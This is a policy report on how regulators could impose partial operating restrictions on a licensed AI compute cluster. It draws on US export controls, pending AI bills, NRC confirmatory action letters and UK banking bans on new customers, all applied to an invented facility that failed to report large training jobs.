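# Partial operating restrictions on a licensed AI compute facility

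## What a partial restriction is, and which powers governments have today

A partial operating restriction is a binding limit on what a facility may do while the rest of its business continues. Regulators in older industries use such limits routinely. A banking supervisor can stop a bank from growing while its branches stay open, and a health inspector can stop a nursing home from admitting new residents while it cares for the ones it has. Governments could apply the same tool to the very large computing facilities that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. If a government licensed those facilities and one of them broke the terms, the government could, without closing it, forbid new customers, cap the size of the models trained there, shut out a particular customer, send inspectors more often, or hold the operator to written commitments.

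### The cluster as a business

A large AI cluster is one or more buildings full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Fast networks connect the chips so that thousands can work on one problem. The operator is the company that runs the facility and would hold the licence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites the high upfront cost of building at this scale as one reason AI developers often rent capacity instead. A customer that rents is called a tenant. Some operators, such as Meta, keep most of their machines for their own use.

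The work is mainly of two kinds, training and inference. A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further. It can use thousands of accelerators for weeks before it ends. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question, and it continues for as long as the product has users. A regulator has reason to treat the two differently, because training can create a new and possibly dangerous model, while suddenly halting inference takes away a service that a hospital may be using at the time.

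Operators see only part of what their tenants do, through billing records and basic technical data on how the hardware is running. Heim and colleagues judge that this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to work out how much computing a job consumed. Learning what data a tenant trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, requires access to the tenant's code and data. Heim and colleagues nevertheless want operators to serve as go-betweens for the state, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks watch for laundered money. An operator in that role would keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off. An AI company that runs its own machines would have to count as its own customer, or it could avoid the rules by calling its work internal.

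This report uses an invented facility as its example throughout. The facility has 100,000 accelerators, one operator and 200 tenants. A few AI developers would probably hold most of the chips, and universities, start-ups and drug companies would share the rest. The licence requires the operator to report every large job, but inspectors discover that it has left some out for several months. They don't yet know why, or what the unreported jobs produced. The operator's software may have mislabelled the jobs, or an important tenant may have asked the operator not to report them.

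### What counts as a partial restriction

A partial restriction changes what the facility does from now on, but only in the part of the business that worries the regulator. The government could instead fine the operator, which would penalize past conduct but leave the machines running as before. It could also suspend the facility, temporarily halting all licensed activity there. A suspension would idle 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day and cut off 200 tenants, most of whom did nothing wrong.

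A partial restriction is harder to distinguish from a standing licence condition, because the two can be worded identically. A standing condition applies from the day the licence begins, without any suspicion of the facility. A partial restriction is imposed later, in response to a particular finding, and should be temporary. A cap on the size of training runs would be a condition if it applied to every licensed cluster in the country, but a restriction if it applied only to this one until the operator accounted for the missing jobs. The operator agreed to the condition when it took the licence, but it will probably want a hearing before it accepts the restriction.

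Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the usual case for steps between a warning and closure in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where they drew enforcement as a pyramid. Persuasion is the base, because most cases should end there. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. The regulator starts at the base and moves up only if the company refuses to cooperate. An agency whose only serious sanction is closure will rarely use it, because the harm to workers and customers would be out of proportion to most breaches, and companies know that. Smaller sanctions make the threat of enforcement believable. This argument depends on the two sides meeting again and on society being able to absorb a breach or two along the way. A training run that produces a dangerous model might leave no opportunity to respond to a later breach,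 so an AI regulator could have good reason to start above the base.

A restriction at any rung must specify six things. The table gives a sample order for the invented facility, and its figures are only illustrative.

| What the order must specify | Sample term |
|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs that use more than 5,000 accelerators |
| Whom it binds | The operator, its affiliates, and tenants that train models at the site |
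| How long it lasts | 180 days, renewable after a hearing |
| How the regulator checks compliance | Weekly job records, which inspectors match against the site's total chip-hours |
| What ends it | An outside audit that accounts for every unreported job |
| What follows a breach | Suspension |

Most of these details can make the order fail if they are drafted badly. A limit on "large jobs" can't be applied until the order defines "large" with a number. If the order binds only the operator, a tenant can take the same training run to another company's cluster, a problem known as displacement. The end date can also conflict with the exit test. If the 180 days run out before the audit is finished, the restriction lapses unless the regulator has kept the power to renew it. If there is no exit test at all, the operator gains nothing by fixing problems early. An order that states no consequence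 for a breach is hard to enforce.

### Chip export licences with operating conditions

As of December 2026, no country is known to license AI clusters specifically. This is most certain for the United States, where no federal statute creates such a licence, and less certain for other countries. Data centres need planning permission and a grid connection almost everywhere, and a telecommunications licence in some places, but governments did not design these permits with training runs in mind.

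American controls on chip exports come closest. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced accelerators may go abroad and to whom, and it can make permission conditional on how the buyer uses them. In October 2024 it created a faster route for exports to foreign data centres that it had vetted in advance. The terms, set out in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), are much like those of a facility licence. An applicant had to supply a list of current and potential customers, a security plan and an account of how much computing each use required, and its government had to give assurances to the US government. The Bureau granted approval by letter, with conditions tailored to the risk. Its examples included a ban on access for anyone working for a blacklisted entity, a ceiling on the computing power that entities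 or countries of concern could obtain, and on-site reviews by American officials. The data centre had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were.

An American regulator has already named a ban on certain customers, a compute limit and a duty to admit inspectors among the terms it could write into an operator's approval letter. This programme binds a facility, or at least the company that runs it at approved locations. The Bureau has since amended that part of its regulations, so the 2024 text is better evidence of what such a letter can look like than of current law.

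Later rules reach the facility less directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January 2026, covers chips of the class of Nvidia's H200. The Bureau had previously presumed that it would deny applications to export these chips to China. Under the revision, it judges each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. Some conditions concern trade. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. Other conditions concern how the buyer runs its facility. The buyer must carry out know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. It must also limit the training and inference it sells,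 so that unauthorised parties cannot gain access to the chips. The application must list remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Because the exporter applies and certifies, the rule binds the exporter and affects the facility through its supplier.

The US government drafted a far broader scheme that lasted only weeks. Almost every foreign buyer of advanced American accelerators would have needed its approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, which cited Bloomberg. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get a simplified review. Larger orders would need clearance before anyone could apply for an export licence, and a company with 200,000 of the chips in one country would need a deal between that country's government and Washington. According to Capacity's *Washington* (2026), the conditions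 for clusters that needed clearance could include detailed disclosure of the business model and visits by American officials. The invented facility would have fallen in this middle tier if it were abroad and used chips of that kind.

The draft never took effect. The Commerce Department sent it to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the official notice gave no explanation.

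The rule that did arrive, on November 19, 2026, has a narrower geographic scope but regulates more of how a cluster is run. For years, a company that could not lawfully buy the chips could rent them in a third country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The Bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of the gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and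 social media use, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's peak speed weighted by the precision of its arithmetic. The January rule covered chips rated below 21,000 units. At that rating, about 570 chips reach the threshold, just over 0.5% of the invented facility. Data centres that share resources over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold simply by spreading a customer across linked sites.

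This rule applies first to exporters, but it can also apply to the facility. An operator that imported its chips for permitted customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get its own licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until about the middle of February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions."

Measured against the six requirements in the table, the November rule is precise about what it limits and whom it binds, but weaker on the rest. Companies do much of the checking themselves, since they must investigate who owns their customers. The rule has no end date or exit test because it is a standing rule, not a response to a breach. Export law carries fines and criminal penalties, but the particular power these rules provide is to block future chip shipments, which matters most to an operator that wants to grow. An operator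 that already has 100,000 accelerators and plans to add no more has less to lose. The rules largely do not apply to a cluster inside the United States that buys its chips domestically.

### Bills and proposals in Washington

Congress has been focusing on AI developers and models rather than compute facilities. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over providers of general-purpose models.

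Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most drastic bill on September 23, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level department had written its rules. After that, firms would have to submit plans before developing a model and win approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would bind developers and models, and the sponsors' summary includes no licence for facilities. Its listed penalties, up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, belong at the top of Ayres and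 Braithwaite's pyramid. The new department could also supervise the removal of a dangerous capability from a system, which is a partial remedy of a sort, though for a model rather than a facility.

At about the same time, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a more moderate bill in the Senate. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would place a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design those models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, and the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have. In the House, a bipartisan group had introduced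 the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of a much longer discussion draft. Its full name refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, which also sound like demands on developers.

The most detailed recent proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In June he asked for mandatory testing that went beyond President Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation and rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the principles. Developers would assess the risks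 whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. A speed limit, perhaps with a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, would guard against AI that improves itself without people. The fifth principle is to moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

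All five bind developers or their models. The second comes closest to a restriction on operations, because it would let the government stop internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But if a developer rents its chips, an order to stop a training run would not apply to the operator of the data centre where the run takes place. Amodei's only proposal for data centres is to block remote access to them from China.

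Whether any of this becomes law depends on the Congress that sits from January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any bill that passes.

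## Confirmatory action letters and other ways of imposing a restriction

A regulator can restrict what a facility does by ordering the operator to comply, or by persuading the operator to agree and then putting the agreement in writing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and other users of nuclear material, does both, and calls the written agreement a confirmatory action letter. An AI regulator might want something similar for the first days after a breach, because an agency can send such a letter before it has worked out exactly what happened. The drawback is that most of the letter isn't legally binding.

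### From first phone call to closing letter

The *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Manual* (2024) allows staff to send a confirmatory action letter only when they need "to remove significant concerns about health and safety, safeguards, or the environment." Under the manual, the problem should also be serious enough that staff would probably issue an order if the licensee refused to cooperate. Staff need a sound technical or regulatory reason for what they ask, but they don't have to prove a violation first.

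NRC staff then talk to the licensee, by phone or in person. Some negotiation is normal, since the licensee has to agree to the letter's contents. The licensee might commit to an independent audit, better training, an investigation into an equipment failure, or a voluntary halt until the NRC approves a restart. Sometimes the licensee writes first with its own plan and staff accept it in a short reply, although the manual discourages them from doing this routinely. For companies that handle radioactive material but don't run reactors, a letter can also confirm temporary measures that keep a site safe enough to avoid an immediate suspension, which is very close to the purpose of a partial restriction.

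The letter follows a template and describes the problem, how it came to light, who agreed to what, and by when. The licensee must write back if it understands the commitments differently or will miss a date, before it departs from any commitment, and when it has finished. The template also includes a warning that the NRC can still penalize the violations that led to the letter and can turn the commitments into an order. A regional administrator usually signs the letter, and for an operating reactor, the head of the NRC's reactor office must also agree. The agency publishes the letter where possible but doesn't normally issue a press release.

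Staff decide case by case whether they need an inspection before closing a confirmatory action letter. Every office that helped to write the letter must agree that the licensee has done enough, and the office that sent it then closes it in writing. Staff can sometimes let a nuclear plant restart by phone before the written notice arrives. An AI regulator should be more cautious about giving permission by phone, because the operator could begin a very large training run the same day.

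### Legal force

A licensee does not break the law merely by breaking a commitment in a letter, but Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act and the regulations under it do require the licensee to tell the NRC about misunderstandings, missed deadlines and completed work. A licensee that falls behind schedule is therefore in a much better legal position if it reports the delay.

If a licensee breaks its commitments, the NRC can send a notice of deviation, which is a formal request for an explanation and a plan to put things right. It can also demand information to help it decide whether it can still trust the company, or issue an order that makes the commitments legally binding. Under the manual, staff should skip the letter and issue an order if the licensee won't agree, if it may not keep its word, if the letter probably won't work, or if there is "an integrity issue."

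The NRC has revised its rules on confirmatory action letters since that edition of the manual. The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions* would redefine the letter as a tool for "specific concerns" and drop the word "significant." Staff explained that "significant" already had a different meaning in the agency's scale of violations, and that they were in practice using letters to record company improvement plans, most of which did not address significant safety concerns. They also noted that the agency defined a letter more strictly than a confirmatory order, although only the order is enforceable. No member of the public commented on the change.

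*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commissioners approved the whole package of revisions, subject to edits. The NRC announced the revised Enforcement Policy in the Federal Register (NRC, 2026), and it took effect on February 27, 2026. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), the July edition of the manual dropped its references to the old definition because the Policy had updated that definition. The notice lists no change to the letter's legal force.

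Defining confirmatory action letters more loosely can weaken them. They work in large part because the licensee believes an order will follow if it refuses, and that is harder to believe if the agency also sends letters about routine improvement plans.

### Orders, with and without consent

Like a confirmatory action letter, a confirmatory order starts with the NRC and the licensee agreeing on terms. The agency then issues those terms as an order, and breaking it, unlike breaking a letter, is a violation. The August 2025 Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2025) set the base penalty for the most serious violation at a power reactor at $360,000, roughly the legal maximum per violation per day. If accelerators rent for $2 an hour, the invented facility would earn that in less than two hours. A law on AI clusters would need much larger fines, or it would have to rely on the threat of suspension.

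Confirmatory orders often result from mediation, and they can require more than the agency could easily impose on its own. NRC staff gave the example of a company that agrees to make changes at all its nuclear plants after trouble at one of them, which ordinary enforcement would not necessarily require. In return, the agency may reduce or drop a penalty. One commenter asked why a settlement should have to be broader than ordinary enforcement when the aim ought to be the best balance for everyone. Staff replied that an agency that gives up a penalty should get something for it. For AI, a mediated order covering all of an operator's clusters would limit the operator's ability to shift restricted work from one cluster to another.

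The NRC can also issue an order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence, or to forbid a particular practice, even if the licensee opposes it. Normally the agency must first offer a hearing, but it can skip that step and make the order effective at once if public health, safety or security requires it, or if the violation was willful. Letters are usually faster than orders, but in an emergency an order can be just as quick, provided the agency is ready to defend it.

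### The 2012 audit

In 2012 the NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), examined how the whole agency used confirmatory action letters. The OIG's *Audit of NRC's Use of Confirmatory Action Letters* made four basic recommendations. The NRC should put one office in charge of the letters, rewrite its guidance so that it used them consistently, audit them periodically, and set up a system to track them all. Regional offices and several headquarters offices can all send these letters, and without a central list it is difficult to see whether two licensees with the same problem got the same treatment, or whether anyone followed up.

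The NRC seems to have taken the inspector general's advice. By 2024 its manual made the Office of Enforcement the "centralized control point" for letters, almost exactly the inspector general's phrase, and had it arrange periodic audits. Each letter also got a case number in the agency's enforcement database, though the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2025) reports that a newer system has replaced that database. Staff must notify the office before sending a letter, but they don't need its approval.

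An AI regulator could run into the same trouble sooner, because it would probably be small and in constant contact with a few operators, and its staff would be tempted to settle problems by email. A public register listing every agreed restriction, its start date and the test for lifting it would be easy to set up at the beginning.

### San Onofre

The best-known dispute over a confirmatory action letter began in the same year as the audit, at San Onofre, a nuclear plant that Southern California Edison ran on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Edison had installed new steam generators, built by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, at the plant's two working reactors in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them.

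On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked, and Edison shut the reactor down. Unit 2 was already offline for refuelling. Inspections found that tubes in Unit 3 had been vibrating and rubbing against one another, and eight of them failed pressure tests. Unit 2 had some of the same wear, but much less. On March 27 the NRC sent Edison a confirmatory action letter, confirming that Edison had agreed to find the cause, take steps to prevent more damage, and keep both reactors off until the NRC had finished its review.

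In October Edison in effect proposed a partial restriction on itself. It would restart Unit 2 at 70% power, run it for about five months, and then shut it down to inspect the tubes. Edison argued that at lower power the steam would not shake the tubes hard enough to cause the damage seen in Unit 3.

In June, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had petitioned for a hearing. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests are at stake can ask for a hearing when the NRC amends a licence, but nobody gets one when the NRC and a company exchange letters. The group argued that the letter process was in effect a licence amendment. In November the commissioners sent the question to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges within the agency.

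On May 13, 2013, the board agreed with Friends of the Earth for three reasons. First, Edison's licence required the tubes to hold up across the full range of normal operation, including full power, but Edison's plan showed only that they would hold up at 70%. Second, the plan would let Edison operate outside the limits of its licence. Third, running damaged generators at reduced power to see how they behaved was the kind of test or experiment that needed a licence amendment.

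The ruling let opponents demand a hearing before a restart, but it did not forbid the restart itself. On June 7 Edison announced that it would close both reactors for good. It blamed the uncertainty over whether and when Unit 2 could run again, and expected that hearings and appeals could add more than a year of delay. In December the commissioners vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made the dispute moot. A vacated ruling sets no precedent, so the question the board answered is still open.

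The NRC's 2024 manual instructs staff not to treat a letter, or the steps needed to close one, as a licence amendment, and to handle any actual amendment separately. Telling the two apart is hard, but the board's reasoning is a useful guide even without legal force. A restriction that only removes permission is unlikely to be an amendment. Edison's plan was different because, in the board's view, it would have given the company authority it didn't have.

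An AI regulator could easily make this mistake. Suppose the invented operator can't fix its job-labelling software for three months, and the regulator agrees by letter to accept weekly spreadsheets instead of the reports the licence requires. The letter would relax the licence, with no public process, for a company that has already failed to report.

### Hearings and courts

The objection from Friends of the Earth applies beyond San Onofre. A confirmatory action letter is an agreement between a regulator and a company, and neither the people who bear the risk nor the company's customers take part in negotiating it. At the AI facility, a tenant might lose access to 20,000 accelerators halfway through a training run because of an agreement it never saw.

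Defenders of letters can reply that letters get results quickly and keep the company talking to the agency. A licensee that has agreed to an audit is more likely to help the auditors than one that is fighting in court. The agency also doesn't have to defend its evidence before it has finished collecting it. Formal orders also don't guarantee outsiders a hearing on whether the restrictions are strict enough. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the attorney general of Massachusetts wanted a hearing because he thought an order requiring improvements at the Pilgrim nuclear plant was too weak. A federal appeals court allowed the NRC to limit any hearing to whether it should uphold the order as written, which excluded people who wanted a tougher one.

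The reply is strongest for the first few weeks and weakens as an interim deal becomes the normal way of running the facility. A sensible compromise would let a regulator act by letter at once but require a formal order, with an opportunity for a hearing, to keep the restriction past a fixed date.

NRC staff may not use a confirmatory action letter to remove a person from licensed work or restrict what that person can do. They must issue an order, because the decision affects individual rights and anyone it harms must have the chance of a hearing. The same reasoning would rule out using a letter to bar a named tenant from an AI cluster.

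In the United States, whether someone can challenge a letter in court depends mostly on whether the letter is final. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, stated the test in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2021). A court can review a letter only if the letter completes the agency's decision-making, so a tentative view doesn't count. The letter must also have legal consequences, which means that it "imposes an obligation, denies a right, or fixes some legal relationship."

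That case concerned a letter about waste disposal. For years the NRC had told nuclear plants in certain states that they could get state approval to dispose of very low-level radioactive waste. It reversed that position in a 2016 notice, and in a 2018 reply to a Texas plant it said the new position was mandatory. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, challenged a 2019 letter. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because that letter only repeated what the agency had already decided. The reply to the Texas plant had removed any doubt left by the 2016 notice, and the institute had known about that reply since February 2019.

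A confirmatory action letter would probably fail the second condition, since its main commitments don't bind anyone. But the court repeated an earlier holding that standard disclaimers of legal effect don't settle the matter, and it accepted that non-binding guidance can become final once an agency threatens to enforce it. Under the NRC's test, staff should send a letter only when they would probably issue an order if the licensee refused, so a tenant could argue that the operator never had a real choice. The regulator would answer that the operator made the promise and cut the tenant off, and on the current case law the regulator would probably win. The tenant would have a better chance of challenging an order, if the agency issued one, but would have to sue promptly, because a later letter that merely restated the order would not give it another opportunity.

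### Binding agreements in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, can restrict a firm through a process that is cooperative, like a confirmatory action letter, but has the legal force of an order. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a firm can apply to have a requirement placed on its own permission to do business, which people in the industry call a voluntary requirement. In practice the regulator often suggests this, and the firm applies because the regulator would otherwise impose a requirement on its own initiative. The requirement can oblige the firm to do something or to stop doing it, and it can have an end date.

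Once in place, a voluntary requirement binds the firm just as an imposed one does, and the regulator can fine a firm that breaks it. It fined Monzo and Starling, two app-based banks, after they took on high-risk customers they had agreed to refuse. The regulator normally lists requirements on a public register. If it imposes one without consent, it must give reasons and let the firm respond, and the firm can take the matter to an independent tribunal. An urgent requirement can take effect before any of these steps.

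The European Union has a comparable procedure for AI models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (roughly, one capable enough to cause large-scale harm) offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

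The provider gets its case closed and the Commission gets enforceable promises without a long dispute over who was at fault. But Article 93 applies only to companies that provide models, so it doesn't cover a data centre operator that merely rents out chips. Unlike EU competition law, which has used binding commitments for two decades, it has no express rule for reopening a case if the provider gave false information. The AI Act's article on fines covers failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention broken commitments. The Commission would probably argue that breaking a commitment counts as such a failure, and a provider facing a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover would probably contest that.

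| Instrument | Must the company agree? | Is it binding? | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC confirmatory action letter | Yes | Only the duty to report | A request for an explanation, a demand for information, or an order |
| NRC confirmatory order | Yes | Yes | A civil penalty or a stricter order |
| NRC order without consent | No | Yes | A civil penalty, suspension or revocation |
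| UK voluntary requirement | Yes, the firm applies for it | Yes | A fine, public censure or loss of permission |
| UK imposed requirement | No | Yes | A fine, public censure or loss of permission |
| EU commitments under Article 93 | Yes, the provider offers them | Yes | Probably a fine |

For AI clusters the British model looks best. It keeps the negotiation, but a regulator that catches an operator breaking an agreed restriction doesn't have to start again with an order. The NRC can rely on non-binding letters partly because it has resident inspectors at every operating plant and a reactor is hard to run in secret. A training run is much easier to hide among other jobs.

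### A letter to the invented facility

While inspectors are still looking for the cause of the missing job reports, a first letter to the operator could contain these terms. The numbers are illustrative.

1. From noon tomorrow, the operator will not run any training job on more than 5,000 accelerators, whether for itself, an affiliate or a tenant. Inference and smaller jobs may continue.
2. The operator will not divide a larger job to stay under the limit or move it to another site that it or an affiliate controls.
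3. The operator will preserve every record of the unreported jobs. Each Monday it will send the regulator complete job records for the site, in addition to the reports that the licence already requires.
4. Within 14 days the operator will hire an outside auditor whom the regulator accepts. The auditor will report to the operator and the regulator at the same time, within 120 days.
5. The operator will write to the regulator before it departs from any of these terms, and within 24 hours if it learns that it has already done so.
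6. The restriction will end when the regulator confirms in writing that the audit has accounted for every unreported job. If 180 days pass first, the regulator may extend the restriction only by an order, after offering a hearing.
7. If the operator breaks any of these terms, the regulator may make them binding by immediate order or suspend the facility. It may also penalize the original failure to report.
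8. The regulator will publish this letter within five days, without tenants' trade secrets. Tenants and members of the public may comment in writing.

A confirmatory action letter binds only the operator, since the tenants haven't signed it. A hosting contract may excuse an operator that turns work away because of a government order, but a tenant could argue that an operator that volunteered for the restriction has broken the contract. Some operators might therefore prefer a confirmatory order with the same terms.

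The regulator should also draft that order before it sends the letter. If a software fault caused the missing reports, the letter may be enough. If inspectors find that the operator agreed to a tenant's request to hide the jobs, the regulator is dealing with an integrity problem and should replace the letter with an order that day.

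## Bans on taking on new customers

The sample letter to the invented operator would halt its largest training runs but still let it sign up new customers. That would be unwise if weak customer checks caused the missing job reports, because new customers would go through the same checks. A ban on new customers keeps the problem from growing while the operator fixes it, and existing customers keep their service.

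Bank supervisors have used these bans to keep out risky customers and to slow growth that a bank's systems can't handle. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wanted to stop the pool of high-risk customers at CB Payments, a British company in the Coinbase cryptocurrency group, from growing while the company repaired its defences against financial crime, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises the country's banks, was concerned about growth at Kotak Mahindra Bank, whose online services kept failing. The RBI's *Supervisory Action against Kotak Mahindra Bank Limited under Section 35A* (2024) cites a rapid rise in digital transactions that was putting more load on already deficient systems.

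Both concerns could arise at an AI cluster. An operator may not know who its tenants are, or its reporting software may fail to record some jobs as the number of tenants grows. But a ban on new customers doesn't restrict existing tenants. If one of them ran the unreported jobs, it could keep running them, so the regulator of the invented facility would want the ban in addition to the limit on training runs.

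### Kinds of ban

A total ban is the simplest to write. In October 2016 the FCA fined Sonali Bank (UK) and barred it for 168 days from accepting deposits from anyone who did not hold a deposit account there on the date of the FCA's *Final Notice* (2016). A regulator can also block just one sign-up channel. The RBI stopped Kotak from taking on customers through its website and app, and from issuing new credit cards. The equivalent at a cluster would be to switch off online sign-up but let the sales team keep signing tenants after checking each one by hand.

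Other bans cover only risky customers, which does less harm to everyone else but depends on a good definition of risk. Monzo, one of the two app-based banks that the FCA fined for breaking voluntary requirements, had no clear definition of a high-risk customer when its ban began. The FCA therefore wrote 19 detailed criteria into the ban. For a cluster, the ban might cover tenants that want more than 1,000 accelerators, resellers, and companies whose owners the operator has not verified. A university that needs 50 accelerators could still sign up.

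A quota allows some growth. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, limited the online bank N26 to 50,000 new customers a month. Limiting the number of customers makes sense for a bank with millions of similar customers, but the invented facility has 200 tenants of very different sizes. Its quota should be set in accelerators instead, because a limit of one new tenant a month could still admit a company that wants 40,000 of them.

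The regulator can also stop existing customers from expanding. The restrictions on Monzo and Starling, both app-based banks, covered additional accounts for existing high-risk customers. This matters more at a compute cluster, where one tenant's growth can exceed the combined use of a hundred small new customers.

### Who counts as a new customer

Sonali's restriction used a fixed date and a fact that anyone could look up, namely whether a person held a deposit account on that date. An order for a cluster needs the same precision, but it has to deal with corporate groups, resellers and tenants whose use varies. A workable definition, with illustrative numbers, might read:

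> A new customer is any legal entity for which this facility ran no jobs under a signed contract in the 90 days before noon on the start date. The test is whose jobs they are, not who pays for them. An existing customer becomes a new customer if another person takes control of it. Use above 120% of an existing customer's highest monthly average in the six months before the start date counts as service to a new customer.

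**An affiliate of an existing tenant** counts as a new customer, because it is a separate legal entity. Otherwise, a tenant with a clean record could bring in any number of sister companies that nobody had checked. The rule will sometimes catch a harmless reorganisation, and the regulator can then grant an exemption. Customers that the operator's own affiliates send over also count as new. One of the weaknesses behind CB Payments' breaches was its failure to plan properly for customers moving to it from other Coinbase companies.

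**A tenant bought by another company** counts as a new customer from the day the sale closes, even if its name, contract and staff stay the same. To avoid cutting off its users, the order could let it continue at its existing level for 30 days while the operator runs the same ownership checks on the buyer that a ban on a named tenant requires.

**A reseller's client** is new if its jobs did not run at the facility before the start date. A reseller rents a block of accelerators and sells time on them to others, so dozens of companies can start using the facility without the operator signing a new contract. The second sentence of the definition covers these companies. Tracking very small clients would be excessive, so the order could exempt those that use fewer than 50 accelerators, with a ceiling on the total for each reseller.

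**A company that has signed a contract but not begun** also counts as a new customer. It has no service to lose yet, although it may have hired staff and planned a product around the start date. An exception for signed contracts would reward an operator that signed as many as it could while negotiating the restriction with the regulator. The FCA and CB Payments took three months to agree the terms of their restriction. Monzo's ban covered processing applications as well as accepting them, yet the bank failed to apply its new controls to applications already in progress. The regulator can admit a waiting tenant by name if the tenant passes a proper check.

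**A tenant that increases its use tenfold**, say from 500 accelerators to 5,000, remains the same legal entity under the same contract. Sonali's wording would allow the increase, because an existing depositor could deposit as much as it liked. Under the definition above, the tenant could use 600 accelerators, and the other 4,400 would count as service to a new customer. This limit is hard on a start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular. A regulator that mainly fears new models could allow more growth for inference than for training.

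A ban also needs to address former customers. Starling took back 294 people whose accounts it had closed over financial crime, and Monzo failed to apply some of its controls when it reopened accounts. Under the 90-day rule, a former tenant would count as new unless it had left very recently. The order could also bar the operator from readmitting anyone it had removed for misconduct, however recently.

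### Starling, Monzo and CB Payments

All three British firms agreed to turn away high-risk customers but kept accepting them for years. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling and its *Final Notice* (2025) on Monzo explain in unusual detail how this happened.

| Firm | Restriction | In force | Breaches | Total fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | No new accounts for high-risk or higher-risk customers | From September 17, 2021; still in force in September 2024 | 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers | £28,959,426 |
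| Monzo | No new accounts for high-risk customers | August 5, 2020 to February 26, 2025 | 33,039 accounts, of which 26,325 were for high-risk customers | £21,091,300 |
| CB Payments | No new high-risk customers, and no payment or e-money services for them | From October 30, 2020 | 13,416 high-risk customers | £3,503,546 |

When its restriction began, Starling added several controls, such as sending applicants with identity documents from certain countries to staff for review and accepting only standard British addresses. Ten months later it found that one of its controls had not updated correctly, letting the 294 former customers return. It fixed the fault within a day but took a month to tell the FCA. A wider internal review, finished in December 2022, found thousands more accounts and showed that Starling had never set up a formal programme to monitor whether it was complying.

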